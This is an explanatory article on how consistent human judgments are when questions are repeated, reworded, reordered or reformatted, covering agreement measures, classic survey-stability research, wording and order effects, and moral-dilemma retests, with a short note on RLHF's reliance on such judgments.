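# How consistent human judgments are when the same question is put in different ways

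## What makes two questions equivalent, and how is consistency measured?

Human judgment is consistent to the degree that people give the same answer when asked a question again, whether in the same words or in a different form. Survey researchers study consistency because polls depend on it, and psychologists study it because it bears on whether people have fixed preferences. Legal scholars worry that similar offenders receive different sentences. Consistency also matters in artificial intelligence, because developers train systems on human judgments about which answers are good or harmful.

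A person's answer can change between versions of a question for several reasons. It may vary in no consistent direction (random error), or the wording, order or format may shift it in one direction (a systematic effect). The person may also have no settled opinion. Some people answer a question on which they have no view (a non-attitude), and others form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question draws attention to (a constructed preference).

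### One question in four versions

Suppose a survey asks, "Is it acceptable for an employer to read its staff's work email?" and has people answer on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). After a person answers, a researcher can ask again in at least four ways.

| Version | What the person sees the second time | What a changed answer points to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | The same words and scale, two weeks later | Variation over time |
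| Paraphrased | "Is it acceptable for a company to look through messages sent from work accounts?" | Sensitivity to wording |
| Reordered | The original question, now straight after one about stolen company secrets | An order effect |
| Another scale | The original question, with only "yes" and "no" as answers | Sensitivity to format |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use a similar list of temporal, framing and order consistency. They add a check of whether a person takes the same position across different questions about the same value, which doesn't require asking any question twice. For changes of format, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, use a set of commonsense questions available in both multiple-choice and true/false form.

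Only the version repeated after two weeks is indisputably the same question, and even then the person may have learned something in between. "Look through" sounds more like snooping than "read" does. The yes/no version doesn't allow a lukewarm answer, so someone who first answered 52 and then "no" has hardly contradicted themselves.

### Logic, information and meaning

Two descriptions are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same situations. For example, beef that is 75% lean is 25% fat. Classical decision theory requires the same response to equivalent descriptions, a principle known as description invariance. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, quotes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who made the subject famous: "Different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." A framing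 effect is a change in answers that comes from describing the same facts in different words.

Equal information is a stricter requirement than logical equivalence, because a speaker's choice of wording also conveys information. Sher and McKenzie (2006) introduced the notion of information equivalence in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* because they thought the usual idea of equivalent frames was incomplete. On their account, as Kühberger summarises it, speakers tend to name the property that is higher than expected, so "half full" suggests that the speaker expected the cup to be empty. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same inference for ground beef, where "75% lean" suggests that the meat is typically less lean than that. Two such frames would carry equal information only if the wording were chosen at random and the speaker had no stake in it, which is rare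 outside a laboratory.

Whether two questions mean the same thing to a reader is a separate matter, because it depends on how that person interprets the words. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 600 people face death and the reader must choose between two programmes. One version offers a sure programme that saves 200 people, or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same sure programme as one in which 400 people die, and restates the gamble in terms of deaths. The numbers match if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, but many researchers have noticed that it need not. One hypothesis, described in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), is that readers take the phrase to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean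 "at least 400". For those readers, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second.

People can also interpret the same wording differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable.

Much of the research on framing compares descriptions that are not equivalent. Describing aid to the poor as a humanitarian act draws attention to different considerations than describing it as a matter of government spending, and a person can reasonably answer differently as a result. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% used this kind of emphasis framing and about 20% used descriptions meant to be equivalent.

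People still have to judge whether the items that software matches are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity measure to look for matching prompts in a set of harm ratings and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs equivalent in meaning. In each of the other four, they expected one prompt to be rated more harmful than the other.

A workable definition is that two versions of a question, case or response are equivalent if they differ in wording, order or format but not in anything that should change the answer. What should change the answer is open to argument, and McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that it can be reasonable to answer differently when the framing changes.

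### Agreement with oneself and with others

Intra-rater consistency is the extent to which one person gives the same answer to the same or an equivalent item on different occasions. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same answer to the same item. Intra-rater consistency can be perfect even when there is no inter-rater agreement. For example, a vegetarian and a cattle farmer may disagree about meat for thirty years without either changing an answer.

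*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the two measures together to diagnose items of text that people label for language software. If labellers repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, the item probably reflects real differences of perspective. If they neither repeat their own answers nor agree with each other, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. If they do both, the item is straightforward. If they agree with each other but don't repeat their own answers, which should be rare, that would suggest a systematic error or a shift in the whole population's values between the two rounds.

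The scheme is sensible, but a first test did not support it. Two postdoctoral researchers sorted items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, and the categories they settled on did not explain the agreement rates. The test was small, with 50 items for each of four tasks and 16 labellers, so the scheme is better described as unconfirmed than as refuted.

Neither kind of agreement shows that an answer is right. A rater who answers 50 to every question without reading it is perfectly consistent. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is also consistent and, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, can pass every repeat test while judging something other than what the researcher had in mind. Groups can fail in the same way. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce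 high agreement. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats a point from Kahneman and his co-authors that inconsistency implies an error somewhere, but consistency does not rule one out. Inferring error from inconsistency assumes that there is a single right answer, which is a safer assumption for a diagnosis than for a moral opinion.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

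Percentage agreement is the number of matching answers divided by the number of items. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes on medical statistics, applies it to the answers of 94 schoolchildren in Derbyshire who were asked "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" on a questionnaire and again in an interview.

| | Interview: yes | Interview: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: yes | 61 | 2 | 63 |
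| Questionnaire: no | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Total | 67 | 27 | 94 |

The two answers match for 61 + 25 = 86 children, or 91.5%. Some of those matches would occur even if the answers had nothing to do with each other, because most of the children say yes both times. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the answers were unrelated, about 44.9 children (63 × 67 / 94) would say yes both times and 8.9 (31 × 27 / 94) would say no both times. That makes Pₑ = 53.8 / 94 = 0.572, and κ = (0.915 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the answers tend to be opposed.

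The correction matters most when one answer dominates. In an artificial example from the same notes, one observer says yes to 20 cases out of 100 and another says no to all of them. They agree on 80% of cases, but their kappa is 0.

Kappa has its own problem, because it depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two observers are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of cases regardless of how many true answers are yes. But kappa is 0.81 if half of the true answers are yes, and only 0.45 if one in twenty is. A low kappa can therefore reflect a lopsided set of cases more than careless observers, so comparing kappas across studies is risky. The customary labels ("moderate" from 0.41, "good" or "substantial" from 0.61) are conventions, and James notes that not all researchers accept them.

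Fleiss' kappa extends the same logic to more than two raters per item. Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows more than two raters, is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when answers are missing or given on a scale.

### Correlation and crossing the line

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the test-retest correlation, the correlation between a group's answers to the same items at two times. With x for the first answers, y for the second, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

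r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It is high when the people who were above average the first time are above average again by a proportionate amount. It is also a common estimate of reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects stable differences and not random error:

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + random-error variance)

The estimate is sound if the underlying opinions have not changed and the errors on the two occasions are independent and of similar size. If everyone answers 50 on both occasions, the correlation is undefined because the answers do not vary.

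A simpler measure is the share of people whose answers to the two versions fall on opposite sides of 50. For a yes/no question, this is 100% minus the percentage agreement. This share is often what matters in practice, since a vote or a "harmful" label depends only on which side the answer falls.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same people. Suppose ten people answer the email question twice in its original wording, then answer a reworded version.

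| Person | First answer | Same words again | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 44 | 52 | 49 |
| E | 47 | 55 | 52 |
| F | 48 | 53 | 53 |
| G | 56 | 46 | 61 |
| H | 75 | 70 | 80 |
| I | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| J | 95 | 92 | 100 |

| Compared with the first answer | Same words again | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation | 0.98 | 1.00 |
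| Crossed 50 | 40% | 20% |
| Kappa for the side of 50 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Change in the average | +1.1 | +5.0 |

When the question is repeated word for word, the correlation between people's first and second answers is almost perfect, even though nobody gives the same answer twice. The correlation is high because A, B, C, H, I and J hold strong views and keep them. Among the four people near the middle it is −0.83, and all four cross the midpoint. Correlation also ignores uniform shifts, so it is perfect in the reworded column even though everyone has moved by five points. James makes the same point about two raters whose scores rise and fall together at different levels.

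*Measurement in Health and Disease* gives data from general practitioners and health visitors who rated the physical health of the same 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Their ratings matched in 44% of cases, for a kappa of 0.13. A weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, is 0.23 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the ratings and 0.35 if it grows with the square of that distance. The notes advise choosing the weights before seeing the data.

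### Error that averages out and error that does not

In the invented data, repetition moves some answers up and others down, while rewording moves all of them up. Averaging treats the two very differently. For the average of n independent answers to the same version, the expected squared error is

bias² + noise² / n

where bias is the systematic shift and noise is the typical size of the random scatter. With a shift of 5 points and a scatter of 10, a single answer has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. A hundred answers bring it down to 26, and no number of further answers will bring it below 25. Only a change in the question, or a mix of several wordings, can touch the part that remains.

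The formula cannot estimate the view of someone who has no opinion. Such a person's answers vary much as they would from random error, but averaging them does not reveal an underlying view.

The vocabulary of bias and noise comes from *Noise*, the 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which deals with professionals who ought to reach the same judgment on the same case. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to cancer treatment, sets out its arithmetic: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Level noise is the difference between judges in overall severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how they react to particular cases. Kejriwal and colleagues describe the starting point as a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each case, with level noise as the standard deviation of the row averages. An invented grid of prison sentences, in years,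 shows the split:

| | Theft | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The judges' averages of 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.67, which is the squared level noise. The judges also differ in how they treat particular defendants. Judge 1 is especially lenient towards the thief, and Judge 2 is harder on the thief than on the fraudster. The differences that remain after accounting for each judge's average severity also have a variance of 0.67, which is the squared pattern noise. The two variances add up to 1.33, the average variance within a case.

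Occasion noise is variation in how one judge reacts to the same case at different times, because of fatigue or time pressure, for example. The book counts it as part of pattern noise. If Judge 2 would have given the thief three years on another morning, the grid cannot show that, and the two extra years look like a lasting dislike of thieves. Distinguishing a passing reaction from a lasting one requires showing the judge the same case again.

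The scheme needs care when applied to opinions. A difference in severity between judges applying the same law is a defect, but a difference between citizens answering a moral question may only reflect different values. In that case, only the part that varies by occasion shows inconsistency within a person.

### Separate groups or the same people

Researchers can test whether a change of wording matters by giving each version to a different, randomly chosen group or by giving both versions to the same people. Tversky and Kahneman used separate groups for the disease problem. About 75% chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and about 75% chose the gamble when they were described as deaths. DeKay's experiment also used separate groups, with each of 1,697 adults answering four problems, either all in terms of gains or all in terms of losses.

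When each person sees only one version of the question, they cannot remember the other version or try to match it, so the difference between the groups is a clean estimate of how much the wording shifts the overall result. It does not show which people would have answered differently under the other wording. Kühberger writes that the 75% who chose as predicted showed the framing effect and the other 25% did not, but the design does not support that count. If 75% of one group and 25% of the other choose the sure programme, at least half of the people would have chosen differently under the other wording, and possibly all of them would have.

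Asking the same people twice shows how many of them changed their answers. Among the Derbyshire children, 67% admitted to smoking on the questionnaire and 71% in the interview, a net difference of four children. But eight had changed their answer: six admitted to smoking only in the interview, and two only on the questionnaire. In the invented email data, the share above 50 rises from 40% to 60% in both comparisons, so if separate groups had answered, repeating the question and rewording it would appear to have the same effect. The paired answers show that four people crossed 50 in one comparison and two in the other.

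The drawback of asking the same people twice is that they remember their earlier answers. Abercrombie and colleagues therefore waited two weeks before calling their labellers back, and of the 30 who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. A longer gap weakens memory but leaves more time for opinions to change. Two earlier studies they reviewed found that inconsistency grew with the interval.

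A study that asks the same people both wordings of a question also needs a noise floor, which is how much answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. If 15% of people switch sides after a rewording and 12% switch when the wording stays the same, the new wording explains very little of the switching.

### How human comparisons train a model

Developers of AI chatbots use human judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and a separate system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so inconsistency in the original choices can affect what the chatbot learns. That inconsistency usually can't be measured afterward because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same output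 twice in the most widely used RLHF data sets.

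## How much do survey answers change when a question is repeated, reworded or reordered?

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same sample of American adults the same set of policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

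Party loyalty was much more stable than opinion on any policy. Among the policy questions, people's answers changed least on Black Americans' access to schools and jobs, and most on whether the government should leave housing and electricity to private business.

Converse found that answers from 1956 predicted answers in 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers would have been better predictors. He concluded that some people have a fixed opinion on a question, while the rest have none and answer at random. These random answers became known as non-attitudes. His explanation fitted the housing and electricity question almost perfectly, and he estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. It fitted the other questions less closely, and he thought a small third group had genuinely changed their minds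 on those.

Converse also considered whether the questions were bad. He looked at people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview and found that their answers on it were almost as stable as party loyalty. The questions evidently worked for people who cared about the issue, although such people may also be better at making sense of a vague question.

### Missing opinions or imprecise questions

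Achen replied in 1975, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, that most of the inconsistency came from the questions. He modeled survey answers, allowing for vagueness in the questions and answer categories, then estimated the amount of vagueness and applied the estimates to the earlier findings. Vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. On this view, most voters have stable attitudes, but imprecise questions measure them with a lot of random error.

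The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same numbers. If 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% toss a coin each time, 65% will take the same side twice (the 30% plus half of the 70%), which matches Converse's thirteen in twenty. If instead everyone has a stable leaning and gives the answer that matches it 77% of the time, the share is 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%.

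| Number of interviews | Same answer every time, if 30% are fixed and 70% random | Same answer every time, if everyone follows a leaning 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 10 | 30% | 8% |

Yes/no answers from three interviews, the number Converse had, cannot separate these two possibilities. Ten interviews would separate them easily, but few panels run that long.

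Another approach is to average several questions about the same subject. If each question measures the same attitude equally well, with independent errors and a test-retest correlation of r, then the average of k questions has a test-retest correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, ten questions combined have a reliability of 4 / 4.6 = 0.87. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found in 2008 that combining several survey items does make people's measured positions much more stable. Many political scientists took this as support for Achen.

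The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because a minority with fixed views on all ten questions, surrounded by people answering at random, would also produce it. But that explanation doesn't fit Converse's account. He found that different people had settled opinions on different issues, in which case averaging would produce little rise. The finding therefore counts against him, at least for broad attitudes. It doesn't show that people have stable opinions on each specific policy, since someone can consistently favour public spending and still have no view on electricity.

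### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. They cited a 1980 panel in which interviewers asked Americans twice in six months about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Answers fell into four categories: one side, the other side, the middle and unsure. Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times on questions like these, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance.

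However, few of the people who changed their answers reversed their position. On Russia, 13% of the sample switched between wanting more cooperation and wanting a tougher line, and on services, 10% switched between cutting and keeping them. Most of the other changes were to or from "middle" or "unsure". Among people who took a side both times, 24% switched sides on Russia and 20% on services.

Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people hold reasons, which they call considerations, on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, people recall a few of these, especially ones they have thought about recently, and answer according to the average, so the answer depends on which ones they recall.

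For example, suppose 80% of a woman's considerations favour a liberal answer. If she recalls one each time she is asked, she will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If she recalls three and goes with the majority, she will answer liberally 90% of the time and give the same answer twice 81% of the time. This would explain why people who know more about politics have more stable opinions, which Feldman and Zaller had each found in separate data. It also explains how a person can change answers often and still lean in one direction over time.

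The test of the theory used a 1987 survey that reached 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the sample answered questions on job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half talked about the issue before answering. On each issue, about 75% of those who talked first showed some sign of conflict, compared with 36% to 48% of those who explained themselves afterwards.

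People whose remarks all pointed the same way should give more stable answers than people whose remarks were evenly split. In the group that explained its answers afterwards, 87% to 96% of the one-sided people were stable, compared with 50% to 59% of the evenly split. That test is nearly circular, because anyone who switches sides and justifies both answers will produce remarks on both sides. The group that talked before answering provides a better test, and the difference there was smaller, with 73% to 88% of the one-sided people stable compared with 54% to 63% of the evenly split. On government services, the one-sided people were slightly less stable than people whose remarks conflicted mildly. Each evenly split group had only 14 to 16 people, and coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the remarks.

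Conflicting views within a single interview hardly predicted whether people would change their answers. One teacher argued in May for more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no hesitation in either interview. Many people apparently change their answers because a different side of the issue comes to mind, without feeling torn.

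### The same question twice in one survey

Panel surveys leave months or years between interviews, so some of the change in answers could reflect real changes of opinion. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, avoided this problem by repeating a question within a single survey. Most of their questions asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates, each with a list of attributes. After a few similar choices, the original pair appeared again. Jenke and King took the design from an earlier study in which none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question.

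Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer when a question was repeated. About this much change can therefore be expected for questions of this type even without rewording or reordering. If everyone were equally changeable and gave their usual answer with probability p, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.23, so p would be about 0.87. Each person would then depart from their usual answer about one time in eight.

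Jenke and King argue that this figure has barely changed in 75 years. Their evidence is a 1948 panel on vote choice, in which they estimate that between 11% and 33% of respondents changed their answers. The midpoint is 22%, but the range is too wide to show that the figure has stayed the same, and choosing a real president is a different task from comparing invented candidates.

In more informative tests of question quality, they compared the old versions of four questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, with versions that survey experts had improved in 2008. Two of the improved versions produced slightly more switching and two slightly less, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This doesn't fit well with the view that imprecise questions cause most of the inconsistency.

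People changed their answers more often when the question was harder. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their position on a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. When people had only two seconds to choose between candidates, about half switched, as they would if choosing at random, compared with 26% when they had six seconds. People who said they had been very preoccupied before starting the survey switched 13 percentage points more often than those who had not been preoccupied at all. The oldest respondents switched 11 percentage points less often than the youngest.

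Jenke and King also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, simulate 1,500 respondents with the same demographic profile. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less than the real ones did.

Their explanation is that people are inherently variable, even when they have preferences and understand the question. To show this, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people didn't. Across eight similar experiments, an average of 50.5% didn't.

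Some of those people may have been hedging deliberately rather than answering at random. Also, nobody has a stored opinion about a candidate invented for a survey, so a 23% switching rate can't show whether voters have opinions on housing or taxes. Zaller and Feldman complained that "measurement error" had become "an alternative name for 'unexplained variance'", and the same complaint could be made about Jenke and King's preferred phrase, "intrinsic human stochasticity".

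Random variation is large even when people understand the question and have just answered it. It is plausible that people with no opinion answer as if tossing a coin on obscure issues, where Converse found his best fit, but this poorly describes answers on issues people care about. Jenke and King cite Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), who found that voters who understand an issue in the same way as their party does give more stable answers, which suggests that knowledge is part of the difference.

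### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941, Donald Rugg published the best-known example of wording systematically changing survey answers. He asked one group of Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a more recent set of experiments on the same two verbs, reports that 75% of Rugg's first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second would forbid them.

 

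As with the disease problem, the gap between the groups puts a minimum on how many people would have answered the two versions inconsistently. Someone consistent either rejects the speeches both times ("not allow" and "forbid") or accepts them both times. If everyone were consistent, the two percentages would be equal. Let a be the share who would say "not allow" but also "not forbid", and b the share who would say "allow" but also "forbid". Then

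a − b = 75% − 54% = 21%

Since b can't be negative, a is at least 21%, and so is the total, a + b. The most consistent public that fits Rugg's figures looks like this:

| | Would forbid | Would not forbid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would allow | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Would not allow | 54% | 21% | 75% |
| Total | 54% | 46% | 100% |

The true share of people who are inconsistent could be much higher, up to 71% if all 25% who would allow the speeches would also forbid them. The calculation assumes that the two groups were comparable and that everybody answered yes or no. If people without an opinion were treated differently in the two groups, that could explain part of the gap.

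*Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) combined all the experiments since 1940 that compared "forbid" and "allow" questions. In general, more people say "no, not forbid" than "yes, allow". The average effect was large, but its size varied enormously between experiments, partly with the complexity of the issue.

One explanation, proposed by Hippler and Schwarz (1986) in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, is that indifferent people support neither a ban nor permission, so they say no whether they are asked about forbidding something or allowing it. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this.

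In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, Holleman (2006) developed the idea in ten further experiments and concluded that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them differently into the available answers. Suppose attitudes towards the speeches run from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and that people say "forbid" only below 40 and "allow" only above 65. Someone at 50 would then say no to both questions without any change of attitude. The 21% in the table above would be the people between the two cut-offs.

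The usual explanation for such a gap is that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, which puts off people with moderate views. Holleman found that the answers to "allow" questions also have a less definite meaning than the answers to "forbid" questions, so people with the same attitude interpret them in more varied ways.

If she is right, 75% and 54% are both accurate and neither is the "real" share of people against the speeches, because the verb determines how strongly someone must oppose them to be counted. This doesn't settle whether someone who says no to both questions has made a mistake. That issue also arises when researchers describe the same outcomes as gains or losses.

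The choice between "forbid" and "allow" may affect people's attitudes as well as their answers. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants read arguments for and against proposals on subjects such as euthanasia and barbecues in public parks. Their attitudes changed more when the proposal was to forbid something than when it was to allow it.

### Positive and negative wording

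Studies of opposites other than "forbid" and "allow" have given conflicting results. In several older studies, people were more likely to agree with a positive statement than to disagree with its negative counterpart, the reverse of what happens with "allow" and "forbid". But those studies used different words, topics and kinds of respondent, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

*Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports twelve experiments in which 1,619 Dutch speakers read a text and rated it. The texts ranged from a leaflet about quitting smoking to an epilepsy charity's magazine, and the readers included school pupils, train passengers and elderly members of the charity. Each experiment drew its questions from the same thirteen pairs of opposites. One group rated agreement with a positive statement ("The text is personal"),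 another with a negative one ("The text is impersonal"), and in all but one experiment a third group used a scale running from one word to the other.

Across the experiments overall, people were more likely to disagree with the negative statement than to agree with the positive one for five of the thirteen pairs: personal/impersonal, inviting/reluctant, appealing/distant, simple/complicated and expert/amateur. For example, a text was rated as more personal when people were asked how impersonal it was than when they were asked how personal it was.

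The other eight pairs showed no statistically reliable difference, but in all thirteen pairs the average rating was more favourable with the negative wording. This agreement in direction suggests that some of the eight effects were real but too small to detect, though the thirteen results are not independent because the same people rated several pairs.

The size of the effect is hard to predict for any particular survey. Between questions worded with "personal" and with "impersonal", the average difference was 0.59 points on a roughly seven-point scale. Kamoen and colleagues calculate that in 80% of new studies the difference would fall between −0.45 and 1.63, so some studies would find the opposite effect. That range is rough because they based it on how much the average rating under each wording varied between experiments, and some of that variation must come from the texts, since some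 really are more personal than others.

A researcher therefore can't correct for negative wording by subtracting a standard amount. Kamoen and colleagues also advise against the common practice of mixing positive and negative questions in one set to catch careless respondents, because mixing adds variation unrelated to the attitude being measured.

### The order of questions

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when neither is reworded. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked another group whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, 73% were willing to admit the communist reporters. By the same reasoning as for Rugg's experiment, at least 36% of people would have answered differently in the two orders.

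That effect is unusually large. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found in 1989 that earlier questions mainly influenced people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also considered it important. Among these people, the shift ranged from 4 percentage points on abortion to 36 on defence spending, and averaged 19. The earlier questions did not affect other people. This fits the idea that a question brings certain considerations to mind, since a reminder should not change the answer of someone whose considerations all point the same way.

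If passing thoughts also cause people to switch answers at random when a question is repeated, asking the same lead-in question both times should reduce the switching. Jenke and King tested this with five different lead-in questions. The lead-ins shifted people's answers, but people switched between the two repeats about as often as before. Order effects and random switching therefore seem to be at least partly separate problems, and fixing the question order solves only the problem of order effects.

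Zaller and Feldman describe two common precautions. One is to keep the question order constant from year to year, which makes trends comparable but doesn't remove the order's effect on answers. The other is to randomise the order. In the reporters experiment, splitting respondents evenly between the two orders would have produced an overall figure of 55%, an average that matches neither order's result.

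Order effects also seem to follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues (2014) tested an equality on 70 national surveys that had asked pairs of yes/no questions in both orders. It states that the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other is the same in either order:

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

Suppose a survey asks whether the city council is honest and whether the mayor is honest. These invented results satisfy the equality:

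| | Council first | Mayor first |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 40% | 50% |
| Only the council honest | 10% | 6% |
| Only the mayor honest | 20% | 24% |
| Neither honest | 30% | 20% |
| **Council honest, in total** | 50% | 56% |
| **Mayor honest, in total** | 60% | 74% |

Asking about the mayor first raises the council's rating by 6 points and the mayor's by 14. But the share of people who trust only one of the two is 30% in both columns (10 + 20 and 6 + 24). If asking about the mayor first had instead led half of the "only the mayor" group to also trust the council, that share would have fallen to 20%, and the equality would have failed.

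The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum physics, in which one measurement can affect the next. The model represents a person's state of mind as a vector, and answering a question projects the vector onto "yes" or "no". Write A and B for the "yes" projections of the two questions. When A comes first, the probability of two matching answers depends on

ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

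The right-hand side stays the same if A and B trade places, so the equality predicts that matching answers are equally common in both orders. The surveys strongly supported this. Any process that only moves people between answering yes to both questions and no to both would also satisfy the equality, so the result doesn't show that brains are quantum devices. The equality also doesn't limit how large an order effect can be.

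### Answer options and rating scales

The order of the answer options also matters. Zaller and Feldman list it among the survey features that many people react strongly to. A common explanation is that people settle for the first acceptable option they consider. That would favour options at the top of a printed list and at the end of a list that an interviewer reads aloud.

Questions can also differ in the type of scale they use. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) describes the agree/disagree format as extremely popular throughout the twentieth century. The alternative is a scale whose answers name the quality itself, such as one from "boring" to "fascinating". In the Dutch experiments, ratings did not reliably differ between a positive agree/disagree statement and a scale with both words for ten of the thirteen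 word pairs. The agree/disagree statement produced more favourable ratings for "interesting" and less favourable ones for "personal" and "inviting". Negative wording affected ratings more than the agree/disagree format did.

Longer scales make people look less consistent, because there are more ways to give a different answer. On the seven-point environmental question, 53% of people changed their answer, compared with 23% who switched between two candidates. Someone choosing at random would match their first answer only 14% of the time with seven options, but 50% of the time with two. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If all options were equally popular, it would be (0.47 − 0.14) / 0.86 = 0.38 for the seven-point question and (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54 for the candidates. A weighted kappa, which counts nearby answers as partial agreement, would probably narrow the gap further.

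## How stable are people's moral judgments about the same case?

People hardly ever change their answers on easy moral cases, but on hard ones they do so almost as often as people changed their choices between invented candidates in Jenke and King's study, where 23% switched. If moral judgments rest on lasting values, they should change less than those choices. People also generally expect moral judgments to be more stable than tastes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that nobody objects when a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment one day and accepts it the next seems inconsistent unless they have a reason.

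### The same dilemmas a week later

Much of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave six such dilemmas to 288 adults, nearly all of them British. Participants rated whether the person in the story should act, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 labelled "Neither". Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed.

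| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient to give five others his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Kill one hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
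| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| **Overall** | **0.66** | **49%** | **14%** |

The ratings that changed moved by about two points on average. Those that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points, so many of these people did more than switch between 3 and 5. Another 11% of ratings changed to or from "Neither". In total, about a quarter of the ratings amounted to a different verdict a week later.

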